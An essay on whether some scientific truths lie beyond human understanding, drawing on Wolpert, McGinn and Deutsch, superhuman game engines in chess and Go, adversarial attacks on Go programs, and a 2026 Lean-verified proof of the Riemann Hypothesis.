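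But this reasoning also seems to predict that people could not have discovered quantum theory. Wolpert sees the problem, and much of his essay is about the gap between avoiding lions and doing particle physics. He suggests that a feedback loop explains it, in which people use tools, writing and culture to develop better ones. But he suspects that the loop only enlarges the abilities people started with and never adds a new kind. He may be right, but if by-products and tools took people as far as particle physics, what people needed on the savanna is a poor guide to where they will have to stop. The argument also assumes that a complete science needs a kind of ability that people lack, which is most of what it was supposed to establish.

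Wolpert's most original argument starts from the observation that every proof and physical theory people have written down is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. Human conversation has the same form, which he finds suspicious. Language developed for purposes such as bragging after a hunt, so it would be remarkable if it also suited the whole of reality. An ant that could think only in scent trails might similarly conclude that the universe was suited to scent trails.

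Finite strings are far more flexible than scent trails, since a digital file can encode a photograph, a symphony or a simulation of the weather. But all the strings in a language can be put in one numbered list, and the real numbers can't, so almost every real number has no name in that language. No one knows whether anything important in nature escapes description in the same way. If this limit does close some truths to the human mind, it also closes them to ordinary AI, because digital computers work entirely with finite strings too.

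A paramecium, a single-celled animal, has no notion of a question. Wolpert asks whether understanding reality requires mental tools that are just as basic and that people can't conceive of. He sets aside facts that are merely out of reach, such as the number of cells in a particular dinosaur. He also sets aside the limits proved by logicians and by his own theorems on prediction, because people can at least state what these put beyond them. He admits that because his essay is itself a series of questions in finite strings of symbols, it may be missing the very thing that would refute it. But he doesn't consider a mere possibility a reason to reject an argument, and he notes that mathematicians trust their theorems even though they can't prove that their system is free of contradictions.

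### A billion species and one exception

Wolpert also offers a statistical argument, which he calls crude. Every other species that has ever lived lacks some concept needed to understand reality, so humans, the one species whose status is unknown, probably do too. He appeals to Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that a run of identical results will continue.

Let *p* be the proportion of species that are deficient, and suppose that before looking, every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance that *n* species in a row turn out deficient is *p*^*n*. Averaging over all values of *p*, the probability that the next one is deficient as well is

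$$P = \frac{\int_0^1 p^{\,n+1}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{\,n}\,dp} = \frac{1/(n+2)}{1/(n+1)} = \frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

After one deficient species, the probability that the next is also deficient is 2/3, and after eight it is 9/10. After a billion, the chance that the next species is not deficient is about one in a billion.

The formula is correct, but it applies only if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance marks one of them as different. Humans are the only species known to build science, a large difference when the question is who can understand the universe. The same calculation wrongly gives odds of about a billion to one against humans being able to write, because a billion other species have no writing. It fails in the same way for algebra and every other ability unique to humans.

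The data are also flawed because Wolpert counts a species as deficient if it can't understand something in human science. Humans can't fail that test, whatever they are missing. The billion results therefore show that people understand more than the other species on Earth, but not whether anyone could understand more than people do. If the comparison is limited to other species that build science, *n* is zero and the rule gives 1/2, its value before any data.

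A weaker argument still gives some reason to suspect that certain truths are closed to us. Monkeys can form concepts that rats can't, and people can form concepts that monkeys can't. It would be a little surprising if the first species on one planet to do physics could form every concept that physics will ever need. But nobody can calculate how likely that is.

### Having a theory and making sense of it

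McGinn's critics found an ambiguity in the word "understand". A person may understand part of the world by having a true theory of it, or understand a theory because it makes sense to her intuitively. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) calls the first *representational access* and the second *imaginative understanding*.

People can learn truths about objects they probably can't picture, such as a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube. The number of corners doubles with each added dimension, so a square has 4, a cube has 8 and a tesseract has 16. Two edges meet at each corner of a square, three at each corner of a cube and four at each corner of a tesseract. Since every edge has two ends, the tesseract has 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges.

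Imaginative understanding doesn't guarantee truth, either. Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the Sun circles the Earth, is easy to grasp but wrong. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn overlooked the opposite case, in which people have a true theory that none of them can make sense of. McGinn claims that humans lack representational access to the correct theory of consciousness, but his evidence, especially in his later writing, is that people feel baffled. Vlerick and Boudry quote a passage from his 1993 book in which "the head spins in theoretical disarray". Such bafflement is a poor guide to which theories scientists will be able to write down.

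The charge is mostly fair. The 1989 article does make an argument about representational access, namely that no method of forming concepts leads to P. But at the decisive point McGinn relies on what would or wouldn't remove the feeling of mystery.

Suppose scientists had equations that correctly predicted which brain states go with which experiences, but nobody could see why the equations held. Vlerick and Boudry would count this as access to the truth. McGinn could reply that the scientists had merely found a very good list of matches and still hadn't explained what he wanted explained. The disagreement is then about what an explanation must help a person understand, and brain research alone won't settle that.

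### Quantum mechanics as a test case

Physicists already have a theory of this kind. Suppose that a half-silvered mirror offers a photon two routes, and that a second one brings the routes together in front of two detectors, A and B. Quantum mechanics gives each route to each detector an amplitude, which is a number that can be negative. (In general it is a complex number.) To find the probability that the photon arrives at a detector, a physicist adds the amplitudes for the two routes and squares the result. In one arrangement the sums are

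$$P(A) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = 1, \qquad P(B) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = 0$$

With both routes open, the photon always goes to A and never to B. If someone blocks one of the routes, only one amplitude remains for B, so the photon arrives there with probability (1/2)² = 1/4.

The arithmetic is easy, and experiments agree with it, but it is very hard to say what the photon is doing. If a ball took one route, it would make no difference whether the other was open. Richard Feynman, who won a Nobel Prize for work on quantum theory, said that "nobody understands quantum mechanics". Boudry and colleagues point out that physicists don't even agree on which mathematical object represents a quantum state. Most use wave functions, but the same predictions follow from Wigner functions, which resemble probabilities except that they can be negative.

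The science journalist John Horgan takes quantum mechanics as a sign that science is running into the limits of the human mind. In his Scientific American article *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, he wrote that physicists accepted the theory because it works, not because it makes sense. David Deutsch thinks it makes sense as a description of many parallel universes, but Horgan replies that very few other physicists find this convincing. Horgan describes at most a limit on imaginative understanding, which hasn't stopped physicists from making extremely accurate predictions or engineers from building lasers.

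The limit may not be fixed either. A beginner has to trust the mathematics and calculate everything, but an expert can often tell that an answer is wrong before working it out, though she may not be able to say how. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis describe physics students developing this intuition through a series of comparisons, from an atom that resembles a solar system to the Bohr model and then to a proper quantum treatment. The solar system was itself once a strange idea, and the claims that the Earth moves and that solid objects are mostly empty space also offended common sense when they were new. Newton made the solar system easier to accept by comparing a planet to a cannonball fired from a mountaintop. *Demystifying mysteries* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2021) argues that such metaphors can build on one another without any obvious end.

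Intuition also affects which theories people find. Physicists rely on a trained sense of what the answer should look like when they work on problems that no textbook covers. People who could only calculate would probably discover less, so being unable to grasp a subject intuitively could in time also limit which truths about it people can represent.

People developed quantum mechanics even though they found it baffling, so bafflement is only weak evidence that a truth is closed to the human mind. But this example can't show that every true theory is within reach, because the history of physics includes only the theories that people were able to find.

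### Minds with tools

Early in the debate, the mysterians mostly wrote about a single brain working alone. Vlerick compares this to judging what a crane can lift by the strength of its operator. McGinn had written that people learn to walk easily and to swim with effort, and shouldn't even attempt to fly. Vlerick answers that people do fly, in airplanes. They also use instruments to detect ultraviolet light and gravitational waves, writing to keep track of more than they can remember, and computers to model the climate. Probably no single scientist understands everything that went into discovering the Higgs boson, but together the physicists who found it do.

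McGinn would probably object that tools only let people do more of the same thinking, while the problem of consciousness calls for a different kind. Vlerick replies that tools have changed the kind of thinking people can do before. Immanuel Kant held that people could conceive of space and time only as separate and absolute. Einstein replaced that conception with the help of mathematics and other people's measurements.

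Boudry and colleagues make the same point with a story about alien anthropologists who visit Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens note that humans evolved among medium-sized objects moving at low speeds, and conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time or wave functions. The aliens were wrong, even though human brains have hardly changed since then. The story is a good answer to anyone who infers what people can't learn directly from the conditions in which they evolved. But it mentions only things that people did come to understand, so we can't tell from it how many they missed.

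Boudry and colleagues conclude from the variety of these tools that anyone who declares a problem closed must show that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, would bring people closer to a solution. Nobody could ever show that, so the demand protects optimism from almost any evidence. They are right that McGinn hasn't met it. But their own confidence rests on mind extension being open-ended, and an open-ended process can still leave gaps, just as starting at 2 and repeatedly adding 2 produces new numbers forever without reaching 3.

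They also expect any limit to feel more like a swamp than a wall, with each step taking more effort but no particular step being impossible. The physicist Max Planck complained that every advance in science makes the next one harder. Such a limit could still keep people from a truth if reaching it took more effort than they could ever make. That would not be closure in McGinn's sense, though, and a faster machine with more memory might reach the truth.

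If a computer does nearly all the reasoning, people may also end up with a result they don't understand well. Some mathematicians had this worry in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-color theorem, that four colors are enough to give neighboring countries different colors on any flat map.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be as far beyond human brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch, who holds that people can explain anything explicable, rejects this in a passage from his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that appears in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. He argues that if human brains lack only speed and memory, people can use computers for both, as they have long used pencil and paper for memory. If Rees means that people lack some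 quality of mind that no automation could supply, he is in effect claiming that the world is not explicable. Deutsch regards that as an appeal to the supernatural, no better than explaining the seasons by the myth of Persephone.

The charge of supernaturalism fails because McGinn's property P is natural, and some other kind of mind may be able to explain it. That no human can explain something doesn't imply that it has no explanation, so Deutsch needs an argument for that step.

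The point about borrowing speed and memory is better. It relies on the fact that a person with enough paper can carry out any computation, but carrying out a computation is not the same as understanding it. One commenter in the discussion of Deutsch gives the example of the Ackermann function, which has a three-line definition:

$$A(0,n) = n+1, \qquad A(m,0) = A(m-1,\,1), \qquad A(m,n) = A(m-1,\,A(m,\,n-1))$$

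Its values soon become enormous. *A*(4, 2) has 19,729 digits, and *A*(5, 5) is incomparably larger. Calculating *A*(5, 5) shows that computing and understanding are separate abilities. A clerk with unlimited time and paper could work out the value by following the rules and learn nothing except a very long number. A student can prove in a paragraph that the calculation must eventually end, although no computer will ever finish it.

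Finding an explanation is a separate task again. Any explanation that fits into 1,000 characters, drawn from an alphabet of 30, is one of 30^1000 possible texts, or about 10^1477. A machine that printed them all would in a sense be a universal producer of short explanations, but it would be useless because it wouldn't help anyone pick out the right one. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch describes science as seeing a problem, guessing at explanations, and then criticizing and testing the guesses. His description is sensible, and it doesn't involve searching through every possible text, but the universality of computation doesn't guarantee that anyone will ever make the right guess.

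Deutsch treats being a universal explainer as more than being a universal computer, and he writes that he only "tentatively" assumes that the various abilities of human minds arrived together in one jump. So his view is best taken as a conjecture about people, and the theory of computation removes one objection to it.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer tested the conjecture by asking whether adults at the lowest level of a national literacy survey could come up with the theory of quantum computing. More than a fifth of American adults scored at that level, and people who do can't complete tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. If everyone is a universal explainer, differences like these must come from what people have learned, what they care to learn, or brain damage. Education explains a great deal, but it is a strong claim that it explains nearly everything, and being able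 to understand anything in principle matters little if doing so would take several lifetimes.

Deutsch could also appeal to teaching. If a superior mind had an explanation, it could presumably break it into steps that people could follow one at a time, which is an advantage we have over chimpanzees. A person can follow every line of a long proof and still not see why the theorem is true, but after enough practice she often does. Nobody knows whether practice always works. Asked about consciousness, Deutsch replied that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery", according to Scientific American's *Is science infinite*. The word "worth" makes this claim hard to refute, since anything that stayed mysterious for long enough could be dismissed as not worth understanding.

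### What would count as evidence

As long as only people do science, they can't tell a problem that is closed to them from one that is very hard. Most of the tests Wolpert proposes therefore involve asking other minds, such as whales, extraterrestrials or the successors that people may design. Machines are the most practical choice, but their results so far do little to settle the question. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90 percent of a set of unpublished physics problems, each of which takes a leading physicist about a day. People had already solved all of these problems, so none was closed to them.

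Better evidence for closure would begin with a machine that reliably predicted something that human science treats as random or arbitrary. Wolpert suggests that some of what people describe this way may only look that way to them. Other machines would have to learn the theory behind the predictions and extend it, while talented people failed to learn it after years of the best teaching the machines could give. If the people kept making slow progress, the theory would be merely difficult. A machine restricted to human speed and memory should also succeed where they failed, since otherwise those limits alone might explain the failure. If people learned to apply the theory to new cases but never got a feel for it, only imaginative understanding would be closed, as it may be for parts of quantum mechanics.

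Closure would look less likely if people learned such a theory from a machine and then used it on their own, for example to find a mistake the machine had missed. McGinn's particular claim would fail if researchers could examine an unfamiliar brain, work out what its owner was feeling, and explain why that brain produced that feeling. Even a long run of such successes wouldn't prove that nothing is closed to people, because nobody can test people on a question that no person or machine has raised.

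## Games in which machines far exceed people

Games can show very precisely how much better a machine is than people at one thing, though they can't show whether some truths are impossible for people to understand. Both players follow the same rules, nobody disputes the result, and machines can play each other hundreds of thousands of times. Chess and Go also provide unusually strong human baselines, because the best players have usually trained since childhood.

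### What a rating gap means

Chess players have Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is *D* points below another's, the weaker player's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{D/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. Equal players expect 0.5 each. With a gap of 400 points, the weaker player expects 1/11, or about 9 percent. With a gap of 750 points, 10^(750/400) is about 75, so the expected score is 1/76, or about 1.3 percent. This means one win or two draws in every 76 games, and losses in all the others.

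After each game, a player's rating changes by the difference between the actual and expected scores, multiplied by a constant, which is 10 for top players. A grandmaster who draws with someone rated 400 points lower scores 0.5 instead of the expected 0.91, so she loses about four points.

The highest human chess rating on record is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, reached in May 2014, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Carlsen was still ranked first in December 2026, but at 2804, his lowest rating since 2010 (ChessBase, *FIDE ratings*, 2026). The free program Stockfish was rated 3759 in December 2025 on a list that the hobbyist site Chess Engines Diary (2025) compiled from almost 789,000 games. Taken at face value, that is 877 points above Carlsen's record, and Carlsen at his best would expect to score about 0.6 percent of the available points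 against it.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every engine's rating would not change the predictions for games between engines. Only games between engines and people can connect the two scales, and such games are now rare because everyone knows who will win. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives two lists for variants of chess in which the pieces start in shuffled positions. Stockfish 18 is at or near the top of both, but its rating is 4093 on one and 3829 on the other. The uncertainty matters little for the main conclusion, because even if the true gap were only 500 points, Carlsen's expected score would be about 5 percent.

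### How close the machines are to perfect play

Games like these can only be played so well. In tic-tac-toe, a careful child can reach that limit, and a superintelligence could do no better than draw with her.

There is a limit to how well checkers can be played, and the best human player may have almost reached it. In 1994 the program Chinook played Marion Tinsley, who had lost only a handful of serious games in four decades. They drew six times before Tinsley withdrew with pancreatic cancer (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, 2020). In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and worked out how to secure at least a draw from the starting position. No opponent, however intelligent, can beat a player who follows their solution. It doesn't show how to set traps for a weak opponent, though, so a program could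 still improve at beating people who make mistakes.

Chess has roughly 10^44 possible positions, compared with about 5 × 10^20 in checkers, and nobody has solved it. Computers have worked out perfect play only for endgames with a few pieces, so the evidence about perfect play over a whole game is indirect. *STC Rating List November 20, 2025* (2025) reports that in 243,600 fast games between engines, 64.5 percent were draws, White won 29.4 percent and Black won 6 percent. The imbalance suggests that many games began from openings that favored White. Testers often choose such openings because the top engines draw nearly every slow game that starts from a balanced one, which makes it hard to tell which engine is stronger. Even in fast games, draws are common between the top engines. *Diary STC rating list* reports a 3,000-game test by Schröder in which Stockfish won 670 games against its closest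 rival, Reckless, lost 256 and drew 2,074.

Chess, like checkers, is probably a draw with perfect play, and the best engines are probably good enough to hold that draw. But the engines borrow heavily from each other's methods, so some of their games may be drawn because both sides overlook the same winning idea.

Elo ratings become less informative as players approach perfect play. A perfect player that beat Stockfish once in ten games and drew the other nine would score 55 percent, which would put it only 35 Elo points higher. AI Impacts knew of no particular upper bound on chess performance, but engine ratings could level off soon even if the engines still make mistakes.

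DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of his generation, by four games to one in 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that by October a new version had won 89 of 100 games against the version that played Ke Jie. That win rate corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points.

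Giving the human player extra stones didn't fully close the gap. In 2018 a program by the Chinese company Tencent beat Ke Jie even though he started with two. In 2019 Lee finished his career with three games against the Korean program HanDol. He won one of the two games he started with two extra stones, and lost the even game. The best human players were therefore about two stones weaker than the best programs of that time, perhaps slightly more. No one knows how many stones those programs would have needed against a perfect player.

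### Passing through the human range

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, has estimated how long machines took to go from matching weak human performers to matching top ones.

| Task | Weak human level | Top human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Checkers | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
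| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 |
| Naming objects in photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

For chess, AI Impacts uses the year in which a program called Rybka reached a rating of 2902, when the human record was Kasparov's 2851. That was after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't prove a higher rating.

For about half a century, then, whether the best chess programs were "human-level" depended on which human they were compared with. They kept improving at about the same rate after they reached the top of the human range. The best program's rating rose from about 800 points in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, or 43 points a year, and then to 3558 by July 2020, or 47 points a year. Both rates are rough, because the 1957 rating comes from a diagram with no stated source and the later ones depend on a loose link between human and engine ratings. Still, they show no sign that progress naturally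 stops at the human record. In checkers, progress did stop 13 years after machines caught up with people, because no further improvement was possible.

The three-year crossing of the human range on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, deserves some suspicion. An answer counts as correct if the right label is among five guesses. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) sets the weak human level at 81 percent correct, the median score of five people drawn from AI Impacts' own researchers and their friends. It sets the top level at a 5.1 percent error rate, achieved by the better of two people who had practiced for the test. Nobody trains for this task from childhood. If people did, the range would probably be wider and machines would have taken longer to cross it.

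Machines can also spend a long time on a small part of the range. Programs that look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina began just below the level of experts and took around ten years to reach it, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*. In the video game StarCraft, the comparison depends on whether the machine may give commands faster than human hands can (Korzekwa 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*). Machines eventually did well at all of these tasks, so the list can't show how often they get stuck below the human level.

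### What people learned from the machines

Professional Go players improved very little between 1950 and 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and then suddenly got better. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made in the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a free program far stronger than any person, to estimate the chance of winning after its own best move and after the professional's move. A move's quality is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 52 percent chance of winning and the professional's gives 49, the professional's move scores 97.

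After AlphaGo, human players' ordinary moves improved by an average of about 0.6 percentage points in the chance of winning. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so against an opponent who hadn't improved, the gains would add up to around 18 percentage points.

After AlphaGo, Go players' novel moves improved more than their other moves. Shin and colleagues defined the novel move in each game as the first one that made the sequence of moves different from every earlier game in their database. These moves were about 0.61 points worse than other moves before AlphaGo, but only about 0.09 points worse afterwards. Players also began making them earlier in the game.

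Memorizing the programs' moves doesn't explain the improvement well. About 40 percent of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, and the other 60 percent improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also got better, although by move 21 about 99 percent of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before. It is harder to rule out that part of the gain is a closer match to KataGo's style, because professionals study with programs much like it. There was also no comparison group of professionals who had never seen a program play. Still, the timing strongly suggests that the programs contributed.

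Professionals' brains did not change in 2016. They had apparently been held back for decades by the examples available to learn from, so the best human performance at a given date can be well below what people are capable of. (AI Impacts makes a similar point about chess, where Carlsen's record is probably higher than it would have been without engines to learn from.)

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find out exactly what people could learn. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. For each position its neural network produces a long list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as another list of numbers, *v*, that separates the moves AlphaZero planned to make from worse ones it had considered:

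$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{at every step } t$$

Here *z*⁺ comes from the preferred line of play and *z*⁻ from a worse one. The product is a kind of score for how strongly the concept is present, and it must be at least as high along the preferred line. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Among the lists that satisfy the condition, the method picks the one with the smallest total of absolute values, which leaves most entries at zero.

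This gave many candidate concepts, most of them useless. Schut and colleagues tried to teach each one to an earlier, weaker copy of AlphaZero, and this step eliminated 97.6 percent of them. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the remainder because those concepts could be described at least as well using human games as using AlphaZero's.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Their scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, 4 to 7 out of 12, 3 to 5 out of 12, and 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 25 percent of the puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and 47 percent afterward.

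In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where a pawn could chase it away, then retreated to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly wasteful detour tempts Black to advance the pawn, which weakens the black king's position. Several moves later, White can sacrifice the queen and still come out ahead. The same sacrifice would have lost the game if the pawn had not moved.

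The study is small and seems to understate its uncertainty. The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but by the usual formula those counts imply at least 0.3. The gain is probably still real, but it is less clear that the particular concepts caused it, because no grandmaster practiced on random AlphaZero positions for comparison. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves.

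*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes a failed attempt to teach one of AlphaZero's concepts, staying a pawn down in return for more space. One grandmaster found the right move before the lesson but rejected the right move in a new puzzle afterward. The players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a more familiar one.

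These results are evidence against the idea that people can never learn a superhuman player's concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* also reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from AlphaZero's network, so its thinking isn't entirely foreign to people. But the grandmasters saw only concepts that had already been taught successfully to another program, so their results can't show how many of AlphaZero's other concepts a person could learn.

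### How to beat a superhuman program

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced a program trained only to find weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and used it without a computer to beat several superhuman programs convincingly.

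The attack won 97 percent of games against a 2022 version of KataGo that examined about 4,096 positions before each move. KataGo needs only about 64 to play better than any person. Yet a novice who has had the trick explained can easily defend against the attack, while still losing badly to KataGo. Elo ratings can't describe this, because they put all players in a single order. A rating is an average over ordinary opponents, so KataGo's doesn't measure how badly it can play against an unusual one.

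Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. All of them failed against newly trained attackers.

- **Practice on the attack.** KataGo's developers began some of its training games from positions with rings in them. The result never lost to the original attacker. But a retrained attacker still won 56 percent of games against the version from May 2024, even when that version examined 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.
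- **An arms race.** An attacker and a defender trained against each other for nine rounds. A new attacker then won 81 percent of games against the final defender, at 512 positions per move, after less than 5 percent as much computing as the defender's training had taken.
- **A different kind of network.** Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which processes the board in another way. It fell for the same trick, so the original type of network wasn't the cause.

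Self-play is the most likely remaining cause. A program that plays only copies of itself rarely encounters strategies it would never choose, so it may learn a rule about rings of stones that works in nearly every game and fails completely in the rest. Tseng and colleagues had expected Go to be one of the easier settings for fixing such a problem, because the program is so strong and an attacker can only place stones.

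### Why games are a special case

People and machines both learn fastest when they find out quickly and clearly whether they were right. The 2016 preprint *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* draws on research into human expertise that lists chess masters and weather forecasters among the professionals who become very good, and intelligence analysts and stockbrokers among those who often don't. An intelligence analyst rarely faces the same kind of case twice and may never learn whether her judgment was correct.

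Machines benefit even more from clear feedback than people do. The version of AlphaGo that won 89 games out of 100 had played about 29 million games against itself in 40 days. At ten games a day, a person would need nearly 8,000 years to play that many. The rules determined which moves were legal and who had won, so training never had to be delayed for human judgment. A program that proposes a new school curriculum can't try it 29 million times, and teachers would disagree about whether it had worked.

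A game also comes with its goal, so skill at Go doesn't involve deciding whether Go is worth playing or noticing that a different game would be more interesting. LeCun's observation that chess rewards fast search is another reason for caution, since much of an engine's advantage comes from that search, which may help less where nobody can list the possible moves.

The size of the machines' lead varies from game to game. The best person was close to perfect play in checkers, about two stones behind the programs in Go, and hundreds of rating points behind in chess. These differences come from the games as much as from the players, so none of them predicts how much better than people a machine could be at physics. Mathematics is more like games than most intellectual work is, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof.

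## Machine-made proofs and the limits of human understanding

Mathematicians work on only a small part of what their axioms imply, and which part depends a lot on how people think. Ruelle (2022) argues this in *The Nature of Properly Human Mathematics* from two facts about the brain. People think in natural languages, and they can keep only a few items in mind at once (seven by his count, nearer four in the experiments Cowan collected). They therefore prefer short statements. To keep them short, they give concepts names, such as "prime" or "group", and use those names to define further concepts.

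Naming is a very effective way to compress mathematics. If each new term combines four earlier ones, a term ten levels up stands for 4^10, or more than a million, of the symbols at the bottom, and a mathematician can still hold it in mind as one item. The drawback is that she will mostly find facts that become short once somebody has invented the right names, and most consequences of the axioms can't be shortened this way.

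Most of these theorems also interest nobody. "34,957 + 70,764 = 105,721" is a theorem, and so is every other correct sum. So human mathematics certainly covers only part of the whole, but this alone isn't very troubling. Ruelle suggests, more boldly, that some results too long and complicated for people may matter to the structure of mathematics. He gives no example, and it is hard to see how he could give one of a result that people can't understand.

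Ruelle's point about long proofs is better supported. If a formula gave a limit on the length of any statement's shortest proof, a computer could determine whether the statement has a proof by trying every text up to that length. Turing's 1936 work implies that no program can do this for all statements, so no such formula exists, and some short statements must have enormously long proofs. Ruelle infers that individual mathematicians working without computers should make slower progress over time. He also wrote that computers basically could not create an interesting theorem, which was a fair claim in 2022 but is now false.

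### Long proofs before AI

A child can understand the four-color theorem, which Appel and Haken proved with the help of a computer. They showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, and used the computer to check that none of those arrangements can occur in a smallest map that needs five colors. In the 1990s another team cut the list to 633, but nobody has found a proof short enough to check by hand. People understand why the method works, but they can't go through all the cases and see the result as a whole.

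Even before AI, mathematicians accepted some theorems without understanding their proofs. One example is the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite symmetry, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. Mathematicians finished the classification in 2004, sorting the groups into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. Ruelle puts the proof at 10,000 to 20,000 pages, spread over many papers. One early part, published in 1963, took 255 pages and seemed extraordinarily long at the time. People wrote nearly all of the proof, yet very few have ever understood the whole, and most mathematicians who use the classification trust the specialists.

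A long proof may also get shorter. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini took 500 pages to argue that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Mathematicians mostly ignored his argument, which had a gap. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages.

### Seventeen million lines

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … wherever that sum is finite, and which mathematicians extend to other complex numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It has infinitely many other zeros, and the hypothesis is that they all have real part ½. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. There are 455,052,511 primes below ten billion, and the standard estimate is off by about 3,100. If the hypothesis is true, the error in counting the primes below a number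 never grows much faster than the square root of that number. The square root of ten billion is 100,000.

Nobody could prove the Riemann hypothesis, but almost nobody expected it to be false. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) notes that computers had confirmed it for the first 12 trillion relevant cases, and that mathematicians had spent a century proving theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true".

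On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note instead of a paper, along with code in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* counts 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 modules, or files. The release also covers the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19.

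*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the note at length. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and he chose the setting in which to try them on the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), Alpöge openly admits in the note that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

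### What the checkers established

A day later, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons.

1. The formal statement is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and in number theory had gone over it carefully.
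2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output.
3. The theorem that Alpöge's code proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Lean's own kernel (the small program that checks steps against fixed logical rules) accepted the proof, and so did several checkers that other people had written in other programming languages.

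The extra checkers guarded against errors in Lean itself. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) had shown that a bug in Lean made a bogus proof of the theorem appear as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version that Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists for Alpöge's code. To go undetected, a false proof would have had to pass several programs written by different people. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, also come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. All the checkers worked on an exported copy of about 62 gigabytes that contained no executable code, so malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere. One checker processed the copy in under four minutes.

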